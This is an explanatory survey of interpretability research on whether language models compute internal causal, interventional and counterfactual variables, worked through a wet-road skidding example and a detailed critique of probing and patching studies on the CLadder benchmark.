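# Cause, effect and counterfactual features inside language models: how they are found and whether the model uses them

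## What a causal intermediate is, and what would show that a model uses one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). People ask these models causal questions, such as why a car skidded, what will happen if the brakes fail, or whether the fire would have started without the spark. Many of these questions take more than one step. To judge whether a car will skid after rain, a person first works out that the road is wet, and then whether a wet road is enough to make this car slide. A language model may similarly compute an internal value for "the road is wet" on the way to its answer. It may also go straight from rain to skidding, because its training text contained so many sentences about the two. An observer can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

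A causal intermediate is an internal value that a model computes between the question and the answer, and that represents a cause, an effect or a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Looking for such values is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The evidence comes from separate studies, mostly on small models with public weights.

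### Where an intermediate could sit

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. After each layer the model has a vector of numbers at every token position, and this vector is the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how the layers build on one another by addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

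$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention part has made its contribution. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The running sum at a position is the residual stream, and every later layer can read it and add to it.

Suppose layer 10 adds a vector meaning "wet road" to the residual stream. The vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it, but layer 20 may or may not use it. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from finding out whether later layers use such a vector.

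Researchers usually look for features rather than single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction in a hidden state, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below), that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also affect what the model does. Many studies use it more loosely. The looser sense is the better starting point here because an effect on behaviour still has to be shown.

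### Three kinds of causal question

We need an exact description of a problem to say which intermediates a reasoner ought to form. The usual tool is the structural causal model, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has one equation for each variable it explains. Each equation sets its variable from that variable's direct causes and from background conditions, which the causal model leaves unexplained. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

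*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) gives the example of a sprinkler that a sensor turns on in sunny weather. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that the sun is out, but turning it on by hand gives no information about the weather, because this replaces the equation by which the sensor controls the sprinkler.

A related example will serve for the rest of the subject. Rain (R) or street washing (S) wets the road (W). A wet road together with worn tyres (T) makes a car skid (A, for accident):

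- W = R or S
- A = W and T

R, S and T are independent of each other. The chance that the street was washed is 0.2, and the chance that the tyres are worn is 0.3.

A question of association asks what one observation implies about another. On a day with rain the road is certainly wet, so the tyres alone decide, and the chance of a skid is 0.3. A question of intervention asks what follows from an action. If something prevents the rain, only washing can wet the road, and a skid needs both washing and worn tyres: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. (Nothing in the example causes rain, so merely observing a rainless day also gives 0.06. Seeing and doing come apart at W. A driver who finds the road dry can infer that it did not rain; a driver who dries the road with a blower can infer nothing of the kind.)

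A counterfactual question asks how something that happened would have gone if circumstances had been different. For example, if it rained and the car skidded, would the car have skidded without the rain? The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the answer with a three-step procedure.

1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from what happened. There is no skid without worn tyres, so T = 1. The rain already accounts for the wet road, so the skid carries no news about street washing, whose chance stays at 0.2.
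2. Action: set R to 0 and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome. Without rain, W equals S. With T = 1, A equals W. The chance of a skid is 0.2.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.06 comes entirely from T = 1, which is inferred from the skid. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the same procedure without its abduction step answers the interventional question. A reasoner that answers the counterfactual question with 0.06 has therefore computed the effect of preventing rain for cars in general, without using the fact that T = 1 for this car.

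The 0.2 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the background conditions are the same in the actual and the imagined case. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that this is the standard reading and proposes an alternative. Under the standard reading, T = 1 carries over because the imagined car without rain is the same car on the same tyres.

The other assumption is that the equations are right, which frequencies cannot establish. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013), show that conditional probabilities alone do not determine the answer to a counterfactual. Suppose that, instead of worn tyres, one chance event decides whether a car skids on rain and a separate, independent one decides whether it skids on washing water, each with probability 0.3. Records of rain, washing, wet roads and skids would look the same as before. But a skid in the rain would no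 longer be evidence about whether the car would skid on washing water, and the counterfactual answer would fall from 0.2 to 0.06. A language model that has learned only how often things occur together therefore lacks information it needs to answer this question, unless the prompt states the mechanism or the training text described it.

### What a step-by-step reasoner would hold

Suppose a prompt says that it rained, nobody washed the street and the tyres are worn, then asks whether the car will skid. A reasoner that follows the equations represents R as the cause and W as the effect that leads to A. In the counterfactual version, where the prompt mentions the rain and the skid but not the tyres, it also represents T = 1 and keeps that value in the imagined case.

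The word "rain" is in the prompt, so an internal trace of it is expected. A more informative value would mark rain as the cause and distinguish it from something else the prompt mentions, such as a full moon. W, which records whether the road is wet, is a better target because it need not appear in the text. The counterfactual question needs two values of W, one for the actual road, which was wet, and one for the imagined road, which is wet only if someone washed it.

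A correct answer also doesn't require W. Substituting the first equation into the second gives A = (R or S) and T, which produces the same answer in every case without computing whether the road is wet. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether it computes W.

### "Causal" and "counterfactual" each have two meanings

So far, "causal" has described the content of a question. Interpretability researchers also use the word for their own experiments. They change something inside the network and call the resulting change in the output a causal effect. A study can be causal in this second sense even if its subject matter doesn't involve causes, such as an experiment that edits a hidden state to find out how a model does addition.

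Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, distinguish semantic interventions, which change the content, from network interventions, which change the model's internals. In their toy example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fills in sentences about the weather, a trip to the gym and a marathon time. They intervene by writing the gym sentence themselves and letting GPT-2 complete the rest, which changes nothing inside GPT-2.

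*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a thesis, also covers causal reasoning and the inner workings of models in separate parts. The part on causal reasoning includes a test with over 200,000 items, on which seventeen language models of the time had to infer causes from statements of correlation and did little better than chance. The part on how models work includes a study of "facts and counterfactuals", where "counterfactual" means a statement in the prompt that conflicts with a fact the model could recall. This sense has little to do with abduction. In interpretability papers, "counterfactual" can mean an imagined outcome, a false statement, or the altered run that the experimenter compares with the original, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

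Pearl's three kinds of question apply to the network as well as to the road. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use them to sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence each one needs. Set side by side, the two uses look like this:

| Kind of question | About the road | About the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a skid on a day with rain? (0.3) | Do the hidden states differ between prompts about wet roads and prompts about dry ones? |
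| Intervention | How likely is a skid if something prevents the rain? (0.06) | Across many prompts, does changing the internal value for "wet" change the answer? |
| Counterfactual | It rained and the car skidded. Would it have skidded without the rain? (0.2) | The model got this one prompt wrong. Would a different internal value have put it right? |

The columns are independent of each other. For example, a study may test a model on counterfactual questions but report only associations about its hidden states.

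Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, as an example. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer, that is evidence that refusal is readable there, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about this edit on the tested prompts, but does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues think that claims about what a single prompt would have produced under an edit nobody ran mostly cannot be checked at present.

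### Reading an intermediate, and ruling out the wording

Once a researcher has named the intermediate, the natural next steps, in order, are to read it from the hidden states, rule out that the reading reflects only the prompt's wording, intervene on the intermediate, and trace where it goes through the model.

The standard tool for reading a property from hidden states is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property while the language model stays unchanged. A linear probe for W computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability that the road is wet. The researcher runs many road prompts through the model, stores the hidden states from one layer and position, labels each one wet or dry, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. If the probe labels the test examples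 accurately, W is decodable at that layer and position.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that lets researchers search for features without labels. It learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Researchers then look for features that become active when the road is wet. This too shows only that a feature is associated with the wet road.

A probe can succeed simply because it is flexible enough to memorise almost anything. As a control task, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. They also recommend simple probes over complex ones, because a complex probe may compute the property itself from other information in the hidden state.

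In the road example, even a linear probe could work out wetness itself, because a linear classifier can compute "R or S". If the hidden state contains one direction for rain and another for street washing, the probe can add them and classify the road as wet even if the language model never computed that. Random labels do not reveal this problem. A better check is to train the probe on roads that rain made wet, in prompts that never mention washing, and then test it on roads that washing made wet. The probe should pass this test if it has found a shared value for "wet", but not if it has only learned to detect rain.

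A reading may also reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the causal intermediate. For example, the words "rain", "poured" and "hose" appear in prompts about wet roads but not in prompts about dry ones. The usual remedy is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the words that change the correct answer, such as "worn tyres" and "new tyres". It also helps to change the wording while keeping the answer the same, and check whether the reading changes.

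### Intervening, and what the answer should then do

The two basic interventions are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes or blocks something, such as a component, a direction or an attention route, to see what fails without it. For a probe direction $w$, this usually means subtracting the hidden state's projection onto $w$. Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run, then continues the computation. Researchers compare the model's answer before and after the intervention, often by measuring how much higher it scores "yes" than "no".

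*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. In the road example, the first prompt says that it rained, nobody washed the street and the tyres are worn, so the correct answer is that the car skids. In the second, it did not rain and the road is dry. If the model uses W, patching its internal value for W from the second run into the first should switch the answer to "no skid". If the first prompt does not say whether the tyres are worn and asks for the probability of a skid, the same patch should lower the answer from 0.3 to 0.

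That switch alone would be weak evidence, since plenty of crude damage could also turn a "yes" into a "no". The causal model makes further predictions that damage would not satisfy:

- Asked whether it rained, the patched model should still say that it did. The patch has dried the road and left the weather alone.
- With new tyres the answer is "no skid" before the patch and should remain so after it.
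- In the other direction, a wet-road value patched into the dry run should produce a skid if the tyres are worn, and none if they are new.
- A value for W from a run where there was no rain but somebody washed the street should change nothing, since that road is wet as well.

The last of these is the most useful. A dry-road run differs from a rainy one in both R and W, so a patch that seems to change W may actually be changing R. Copying "no rain" from the washed-street run into the rainy run would change the answer, because that run would then have neither rain nor washing, while copying "wet" would leave the answer the same. Causal abstraction is the systematic form of this matching between the variables of a causal model and the parts of a network.

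A separate test checks whether the model uses T = 1. It compares the counterfactual prompt, which reports both the rain and the skid, with a partner prompt that reports only the rain. We patch the internal value for the tyres from the partner prompt into the run on the counterfactual prompt. This should remove the fact the model had inferred about the tyres and lower its answer from 0.2 to 0.06.

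### Decodable is not the same as used

An intermediate is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states. The model uses it if changing its representation, while leaving the rest of the run intact, changes the answer in the way the intermediate's supposed role predicts. Decodable information can be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Barez and colleagues therefore use probes to find candidates, not to prove that the model depends on them.

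*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measures how wide the gap can be between what a probe can read from a model and what the model's answers reflect. It covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from many points in training. Xun tested models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight snapshots each, on four families of tasks, none of them specifically about causes. By training step 1,000, a linear probe could separate the two values of the target variable almost perfectly at every size, scoring at least 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. The models' own answers lagged far behind. On the same scale, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers scored 0.524 at the first snapshot and passed 0.9 only at the last.

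Xun then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions. The effects did not clearly differ in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot. Pushing along the probe's direction made the answer worse in four early combinations and better in one.

Pythia may still use the variable. Xun tested only one simple kind of edit, along one direction at one place, and the direction that best separates hidden states into two groups need not be the one that later layers use. Xun likewise presents the result as a test of the assumption that a direction good for reading the variable is also good for changing it. The probe may also have been picking up differences in the prompts' wording, which would explain its near-perfect scores at step 1,000, when the larger models could barely do the tasks. Either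 way, Xun could infer very little from a probe score of 0.99 about what a push along that direction would do.

Negative ablation results need similar care. If removing W doesn't change the answers, the model may have a second copy of W elsewhere or reach the answer another way.

After an intervention succeeds, the next step is to trace the path the value takes through the model. Path patching edits a single connection, so one later component receives the altered value while all the others receive the original. In the road example, it could show whether the value for W travels from the words about rain to the final position, where the model produces its answer, and which layers carry it there.

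*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows why each model has to be tested separately. It studies planning rather than causes, looking for signs that a model selects a later word well before writing it. Probes found information about future tokens in the hidden states. Patching at two positions, the last word of a line and the line break after it, gave different results in different models. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the word to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the line break had almost no effect, and the models depended on the last word throughout.

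## Reading which event is the cause from hidden states

The simplest causal intermediate is a value that marks one event as the cause and another as its effect. In the road example, it would record that rain wets the road and not the reverse. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report that a linear probe reads this direction almost perfectly from the hidden states of language models whose yes-or-no answers are about as accurate as coin flips. Their data support the claim that the models track the causal direction a story states, which is narrower than their conclusion that the models often represent the right answer but fail to output it. The evidence that the models use this representation is weak.

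### The questions in CLadder

Most of the questions come from CLadder, a program that generates causal questions with their correct answers. As Jin describes it, the program picks a causal graph with three or four variables, a type of question, and the probabilities needed to answer it. It computes the answer with the rules of causal inference, then uses templates to turn the problem into a short story. The story lists which variables directly affect which, gives some probabilities, and ends with a yes-or-no question.

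There are ten types of question, covering all three of Pearl's kinds. Applied to the road, they would look like this:

| Kind | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Marginal probability | Is the road wet on more than half of all days? |
| Association | Correlation | Is a skid more likely on days with rain? |
| Association | Explaining away | The road is wet. Does learning that someone washed it make rain less likely? |
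| Intervention | Average treatment effect | Would making it rain raise the chance of a skid? |
| Intervention | Adjustment set | To measure how a wet road affects skidding, should we compare only days with equal rainfall? |
| Intervention | Collider bias | Among wet roads, rain and washing rarely occur together. Does rain prevent washing? |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual outcome | It rained and the car skidded. Would it have skidded without the rain? |
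| Counterfactual | Effect on the treated | On the days when it rained, would skids have been rarer without the rain? |
| Counterfactual | Direct effect | Does rain cause skids other than by wetting the road? |
| Counterfactual | Indirect effect | Does rain cause skids by wetting the road? |

Since the story in a CLadder question states the graph, a model doesn't have to discover which event is the cause. The hard part is choosing the right formula and doing the arithmetic. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats that discovery as a separate task, on a rung below association.

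Many of the stories come from well-known books and papers on causal inference, so a model may have seen them in training and may answer from memory. Jin therefore made two further versions. The nonsense version replaces the variable names with invented words such as "zory" and "qixy", so that memory doesn't help. The anti-commonsense version puts in a variable with no plausible role in the story, either an odd effect such as ear shape or an irrelevant cause such as playing card games. Everyday knowledge then suggests that there is no effect, but in the story there is one. (Ding and Zhang illustrate these items with a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, but Jin's method doesn't produce such reversals.) The version made little difference in Jin's tests. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered 62.3% of the commonsense questions correctly, 63.1% of the nonsense ones and 60.5%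 of the anti-commonsense ones.

Recent models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that shortcuts in the templates are the most likely explanation. For example, a model can answer many questions about average treatment effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on surface features of the text, and it reached 87% accuracy. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The frontier models they tested on CounterBench, a separately written set of counterfactual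 questions with abstract variable names, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%.

Clarke and colleagues suspect that the models learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data, which outsiders cannot check for most models. The shortcuts are a problem for probing either way, because a probe is also a classifier trained on CLadder items and may succeed by picking up traces of the template in the hidden states.

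### Training a probe on causal direction

Ding and Zhang tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (they give the number as eight in their main text). Seven are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the others are Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For each story, they wrote a minimal pair of questions, one asking whether the stated cause $c$ causes the effect $e$ and the other asking whether $e$ causes $c$. In the road example, the questions would be "Did the rain cause the wet road?" and "Did the wet road cause the rain?" Both use the same words in a different order, but the correct answer changes from yes to no.

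They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, where the model produces its answer. They trained a linear probe on the commonsense stories only, froze it, and tested it on 80 anti-commonsense items. This split is good because a probe that had only learned which events usually cause which would fail on the test stories, which are about things like card games and ear shapes.

They also looked for the direction in the hidden state that best captures the difference between the two questions. For each pair they computed

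$$\Delta h_i = h_i - h_i^{\mathrm{rev}}$$

where $h_i$ comes from the original question and $h_i^{\mathrm{rev}}$ from the reversed one. They stacked these differences as the rows of a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the rows are largest. The first of them is the unit vector

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (v \cdot \Delta h_i)^2$$

The top one, two or four such directions form the subspace that Ding and Zhang call $V_{cs}$ ("cs" for commonsense). All three sizes gave similar results. $V_{cs}$ captures whatever changes most consistently when the question is reversed, which could include word order, because nothing in the calculation is specific to causes.

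These measurements have three controls: a sham subspace, $V_{ns}$, found by applying the same procedure to the nonsense stories; a random direction, as a baseline for directions of the same kind; and a probe trained on random labels. The sham is an odd choice because the nonsense stories also state what causes what, so they should yield a similar subspace if $V_{cs}$ represented causal direction in general.

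The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 on every model, while the models' yes-or-no answers had an accuracy of 0.350 to 0.525. The result doesn't depend on picking a favourable layer, since accuracy was still at least 0.919 at layers 8 and 16, which Ding and Zhang fixed in advance. This check matters because the main text says that they chose the best layer on commonsense items, while an appendix says that they chose it by accuracy on the anti-commonsense ones. Feeding the intermediate hidden states straight into the model's output layer gave an accuracy of only 0.500 to 0.583, so the probe was using information that the output layer could not yet turn into an answer. Two Qwen models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern.

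The random-label probes scored about 0.64 to 0.69, roughly 0.3 below the real ones. But Ding and Zhang gave both questions in a pair the same random label, so their control tests whether a probe can memorise particular pairs of events. It cannot detect a probe that responds to the order in which the question names the events.

### What the gap compares

Ding and Zhang call the difference of about 0.5 between the two accuracies "causal tongue-tie". The published figures don't fit their description of both as accuracies on the same items. Several models have a probe accuracy of 0.994, which is impossible with 80 items (79 out of 80 is 0.988) but matches 159 out of 160. There are 160 prompts when each item appears in both directions. The yes-or-no scores do fit 80 items, 47.5% of which have the correct answer yes. It appears that the probe had to tell original questions from reversed ones, while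 the models had to answer CLadder's own questions, which usually require a calculation. A model could correctly represent what causes what and still get the calculation wrong.

The yes-or-no answers don't look like the models fell back on commonsense either. On items that contradict commonsense, a model that followed it should be wrong nearly every time, but these models were wrong about half the time. If commonsense implies that card games have no effect, the model should mostly answer no, but seven of the nine models answered yes at least 70% of the time, and two of them answered yes to all 80 questions. Agreement between story and commonsense barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.537 on the commonsense items and 0.500 on the anti-commonsense ones. Clarke and colleagues likewise measured 52.1% for Qwen2.5-3B on a fresh set of CLadder questions of all types. Small models without special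 training generally do poorly on CLadder, which is enough to explain the low scores.

### Changing the answer format

In a second experiment, Ding and Zhang asked the models about causal direction itself, which is a fairer comparison with the probe. They used the same anti-commonsense stories and varied only the form of the answer. The correct answer was always the direction stated in the story.

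| Answer format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: "Did $c$ cause $e$?" | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| Choice of arrow, $c \to e$ or $e \to c$ | 0.713 | 0.975 |
| Option A ($c \to e$) or option B ($e \to c$) | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The 7-billion-parameter model picks the stated direction almost every time in one format but denies it about three times in four in another. Many of these denials are confident. In a related analysis of the same model, the correct answer "yes" received an average probability of only 0.203. The mismatch between formats is smaller in the 72-billion-parameter model, but it returns when the question asks for the "real cause", and the model's score drops to 0.237.

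The near-perfect scores for the A/B format should be interpreted cautiously, because option A was correct in every item, so a model that always chose A would score 1.000. One of Ding and Zhang's own checks is evidence against such a preference for A. They offered "Yes, $c$ causes $e$" as option A and "No, $c$ does not cause $e$" as option B, and Qwen2.5-7B chose A less than 40% of the time even though it was again always correct. But a preference for a letter can depend on the wording around it, and swapping the two options in half of the items would show whether the model was choosing by letter or by content. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates the letter from the content inside the network by patching between multiple-choice prompts that swap either the correct letter or the correct content.

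The A/B format also removes the answer that common sense would favour. A reader who doubts that card games affect anything can say so in reply to a yes-or-no question, but if offered only two causal directions, will pick the one in the story. The mismatch may therefore arise because the A/B format tests what the story states, while the yes-or-no question tests whether the reader believes it.

Commonsense does not fully explain the low rate of yes answers. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning accepted the stated cause in 31.2% of the anti-commonsense items, but in only 38.8% of the commonsense items, where the story agrees with everyday knowledge. In the A/B format, it chose correctly every time. These results suggest that the information about direction is present and can affect the output, but that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to elicit it.

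### Causal parrots and the controls for wording

In 2023, Zečević and colleagues gave the name "causal parrots" to the older worry that a model may make correct causal statements by repeating patterns in its training text, without representing causes. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) similarly summarises earlier studies that found models memorising frequent causal relations instead of generalising. The same objection applies to probes, which might be responding to words such as "causes" or to pairs of words that often appear together.

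Behavioural evidence is mixed. The shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues found favour the parrot account, but *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that many models reason in a fairly rule-like way about collider graphs, in which two causes share one effect. These models show strong explaining away, and do so more consistently than people. In the wet-road example, this means lowering the estimate of rain after learning that someone washed the road. The study covers only this kind of graph, and we can't tell from rule-following answers what the model computed to produce them.

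Ding and Zhang tested whether their probe simply detects causal vocabulary and found that it does not, using Qwen2.5-14B and 20 items per condition. When they removed the causal verbs from stories with a direct cause, the probe still accepted every one. When they added the words "a causes b" to stories whose evidence said otherwise, it rejected every one.

It did much worse at telling a direct cause from other relationships. With the original template it accepted 55% of mere correlations as direct causes, and all of the cases where two events share a common cause. (Rain wets the road and also brings out umbrellas, but umbrellas don't wet roads.) Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to ambiguity in the template, and they wrote six new families of stories to remove it:

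- two events with a direct causal link, described without causal words
- two events with a common cause
- two events that merely occur together
- stories in which causal wording conflicts with the evidence
- a direct link and a common cause, as two further families with identical observed frequencies, so that only information about an intervention tells them apart

The probe was right on all 24 items in each family, for both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. The two matched families are the best part of this design because they can't be told apart by how often the events occur together alone.

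The models' own yes-or-no answers were also right on every item, though, so the experiment has no cases where the hidden states contain a right answer that the model fails to give. The probe also read the last layer of each model (layer 48 of Qwen2.5-14B and layer 32 of Mistral-7B), and the model computes its answer from that layer's hidden state. A probe trained there can succeed by reading the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to produce, regardless of what the model represents about causes.

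Another result suggests that the probe had learned something specific to the story families it was trained on, and wasn't just reading the model's answer. When Ding and Zhang left both matched families out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on the matched stories with a direct link fell to 0.083, while the model still answered all of them correctly. A probe that just read the model's answer should have been right too.

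Probes also depend on wording when the items are paraphrased. Ding and Zhang presented the anti-commonsense items in five templates: the original, a short version, a passive version, an indirect version and one in Chinese. For Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16, probes trained and tested on the same template scored at least 0.95. Probes tested on a different template averaged 0.672, where chance is 0.5, and individual pairs of templates ranged from 0.450 to 0.956. A probe trained on the original wording scored 0.838 on the passive version, but one trained on the passive version was at chance on the original. These probes did not find a single representation of "this event is the cause" shared across wordings at that layer, though the model may have one.

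Probes on later layers may do better. A probe trained on CLadder's commonsense stories at layer 24 scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of CounterBench questions, whose variables have invented names. At layer 16, the scores were 0.506 and 0.606. Ding and Zhang chose layer 24 after seeing these results, so the finding needs repeating on new data. It is still the most encouraging sign of a representation that doesn't depend on a particular set of stories.

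Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in their main experiment is partly confounded with the format of the question, so they base their claim on the six families instead. If every story introduces the cause first, for example, "Did the rain cause the wet road?" names the events in the order of the story, and the reversed question names them in the opposite order. A probe could then separate the two questions by detecting whether the orders match. Testing it on stories that mention the effect first, such as "the road was wet because it had rained", would show whether it detects the cause or only the order of the events.

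### Other attempts to read causal structure

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct records of controlled experiments, in which each action appears twice, and asked either which variable an action directly affects or whether its effect is delayed. This is closer to discovering a cause than to reading a story that names it. The training questions came from twelve families of procedurally generated problems and the test questions from six others, which reduces the risk that a decoder relies on one template. A linear decoder on the last layer recovered substantial information about the mechanism. In a separate, noisier task, the same model was prompted to reason causally and proposed direct targets with a precision of 0.109 and a recall of 0.323. Because the tasks differ, comparing these results doesn't measure a gap between what the model represents and what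 it outputs.

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) uses generated stories with a background, a condition and an ending. By common sense, the background influences the condition, and both influence the ending. The study tries to recover these three features and the arrows between them from the last hidden states of several models, without training a probe on labels. Its new method recovered the expected arrows more accurately than an earlier one. However, the arrows describe how the parts of a story depend on one another, and a model can reflect that dependence without computing the arrows as separate values.

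*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) varies wording by design. It tests its probe on 50 held-out graphs of relations, each described in 30 different ways, and checks whether larger probe errors go with less confidence in the correct answer. The same design would suit causal graphs, though the relations tested are not causal as such (one question is which variable is immediately greater than another).

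Corr2Cause, the test in Jin's thesis that asks models to infer causes from correlations, would be a harder target for probing. The prompt doesn't name the cause, so a probe couldn't find it just by reading it off the text. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) describes attempts to improve models on this test through fine-tuning and prompting, for example by splitting the problem into sub-questions or having the model build a graph. These methods can improve answers, but they don't show whether a model represents the causal graph when it answers without them.

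### Removing, moving and replacing the representation

Ding and Zhang ran three kinds of intervention on Qwen2.5-7B to find out whether it uses $V_{cs}$. All three took place at layer 27.

In the first, they projected $V_{cs}$ out of the hidden state and measured how far the model's next-token predictions differed between the two questions of a pair. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Over 30 pairs of commonsense questions, removing $V_{cs}$ cut the divergence by 96.3%. Removing the sham subspace cut it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%.

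A large drop is partly built into this test. By construction, $V_{cs}$ is the direction along which the paired states differ most, and Ding and Zhang removed it at or just before the point where the model computes its output. Any direction found this way would be likely to have a large effect, even if the pairs differed only in word order. A random direction is a very weak comparison because it overlaps with almost nothing in a space with thousands of dimensions. The test does show that the part of the difference that matters for the output lies almost entirely along $V_{cs}$ rather than being spread over many directions. A fairer control would remove the top direction from pairs that differ in some other way, such as active and passive versions of the same question.

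Ding and Zhang also tried LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe could read about a label. It reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. If the divergence came mainly from the label, LEACE should have removed most of it. The small reduction suggests that $V_{cs}$ carries much information besides the label.

In the second intervention, Ding and Zhang moved the hidden state along $V_{cs}$ and measured the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers to the 80 anti-commonsense items. Accuracy was 0.500 before the change, 0.512 after they set the value along $V_{cs}$ to the average for commonsense stories, and 0.487 after they pushed it two standard deviations beyond that average. They describe this as an inconclusive null result, because with 80 items they could not detect changes smaller than about ten percentage points.

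The choice of target also makes the null result hard to interpret. The average value along $V_{cs}$ was 26.25 for the commonsense stories and 24.09 for the anti-commonsense ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. $V_{cs}$ separates original questions from reversed ones, so moving from one kind of story to the other changes little of what $V_{cs}$ is supposed to represent. A more direct test would insert the value from the reversed question and check whether "yes" becomes "no". Ding and Zhang describe such a swap in their methods, but their reported results use the averages.

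As Xun's experiments on Pythia suggested, a direction that is good for reading may also be poor for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows why with a standard linear classifier, whose weights are

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. The classifier discounts directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so $w$ usually points somewhere other than $\Delta\mu$, even though the classes differ along $\Delta\mu$. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Steering improved by a median of between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and the restricted probes often performed about as well as the difference between averages. This doesn't do much to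 explain Ding and Zhang's null result, because they built $V_{cs}$ from differences between states and not from the probe's weights.

The third intervention, activation patching, had the largest effect on the answers. For the 42 anti-commonsense items that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, Ding and Zhang replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with the state from a commonsense item the model had answered correctly, nearly always one with the same type of causal graph.

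| What replaced the layer-27 state | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The item's own state | 0 of 42 |
| The original state plus the average difference between donors and recipients | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| The state from a random other item | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| The state from a matched commonsense item | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |

Ding and Zhang read this as evidence that the full state carries enough information to correct more than half of the answers. Whether the result also shows that the state carries information about causes depends on where layer 27 is. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and Ding and Zhang call layer 27 the last transformer block, which fits numbering the layers from 0 to 27. Under that numbering, only the output step remains after the patch. The output then depends only on the donor's state, so the model must give the donor's answer regardless of the recipient's story.

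The model had answered all the matched donors' questions correctly, so on this reading the patch would count as a success exactly when the donor's and recipient's questions had the same correct answer. Ding and Zhang matched donors by type of graph, not by answer, so the 57.1% would measure how often the two answers coincided. The 31.0% for random donors would likewise measure how often the donor's answer happened to be right for the recipient's question.

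Ding and Zhang's tables of probe results number the layers differently, from 0 (before any layer has run) to 28. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* numbers the same model's layers the same way. If layer 27 in the patching experiment follows this scheme, one layer runs after the patch. That layer could still bring in information from the recipient's story, but by then the state at the last token probably already contains most of the answer.

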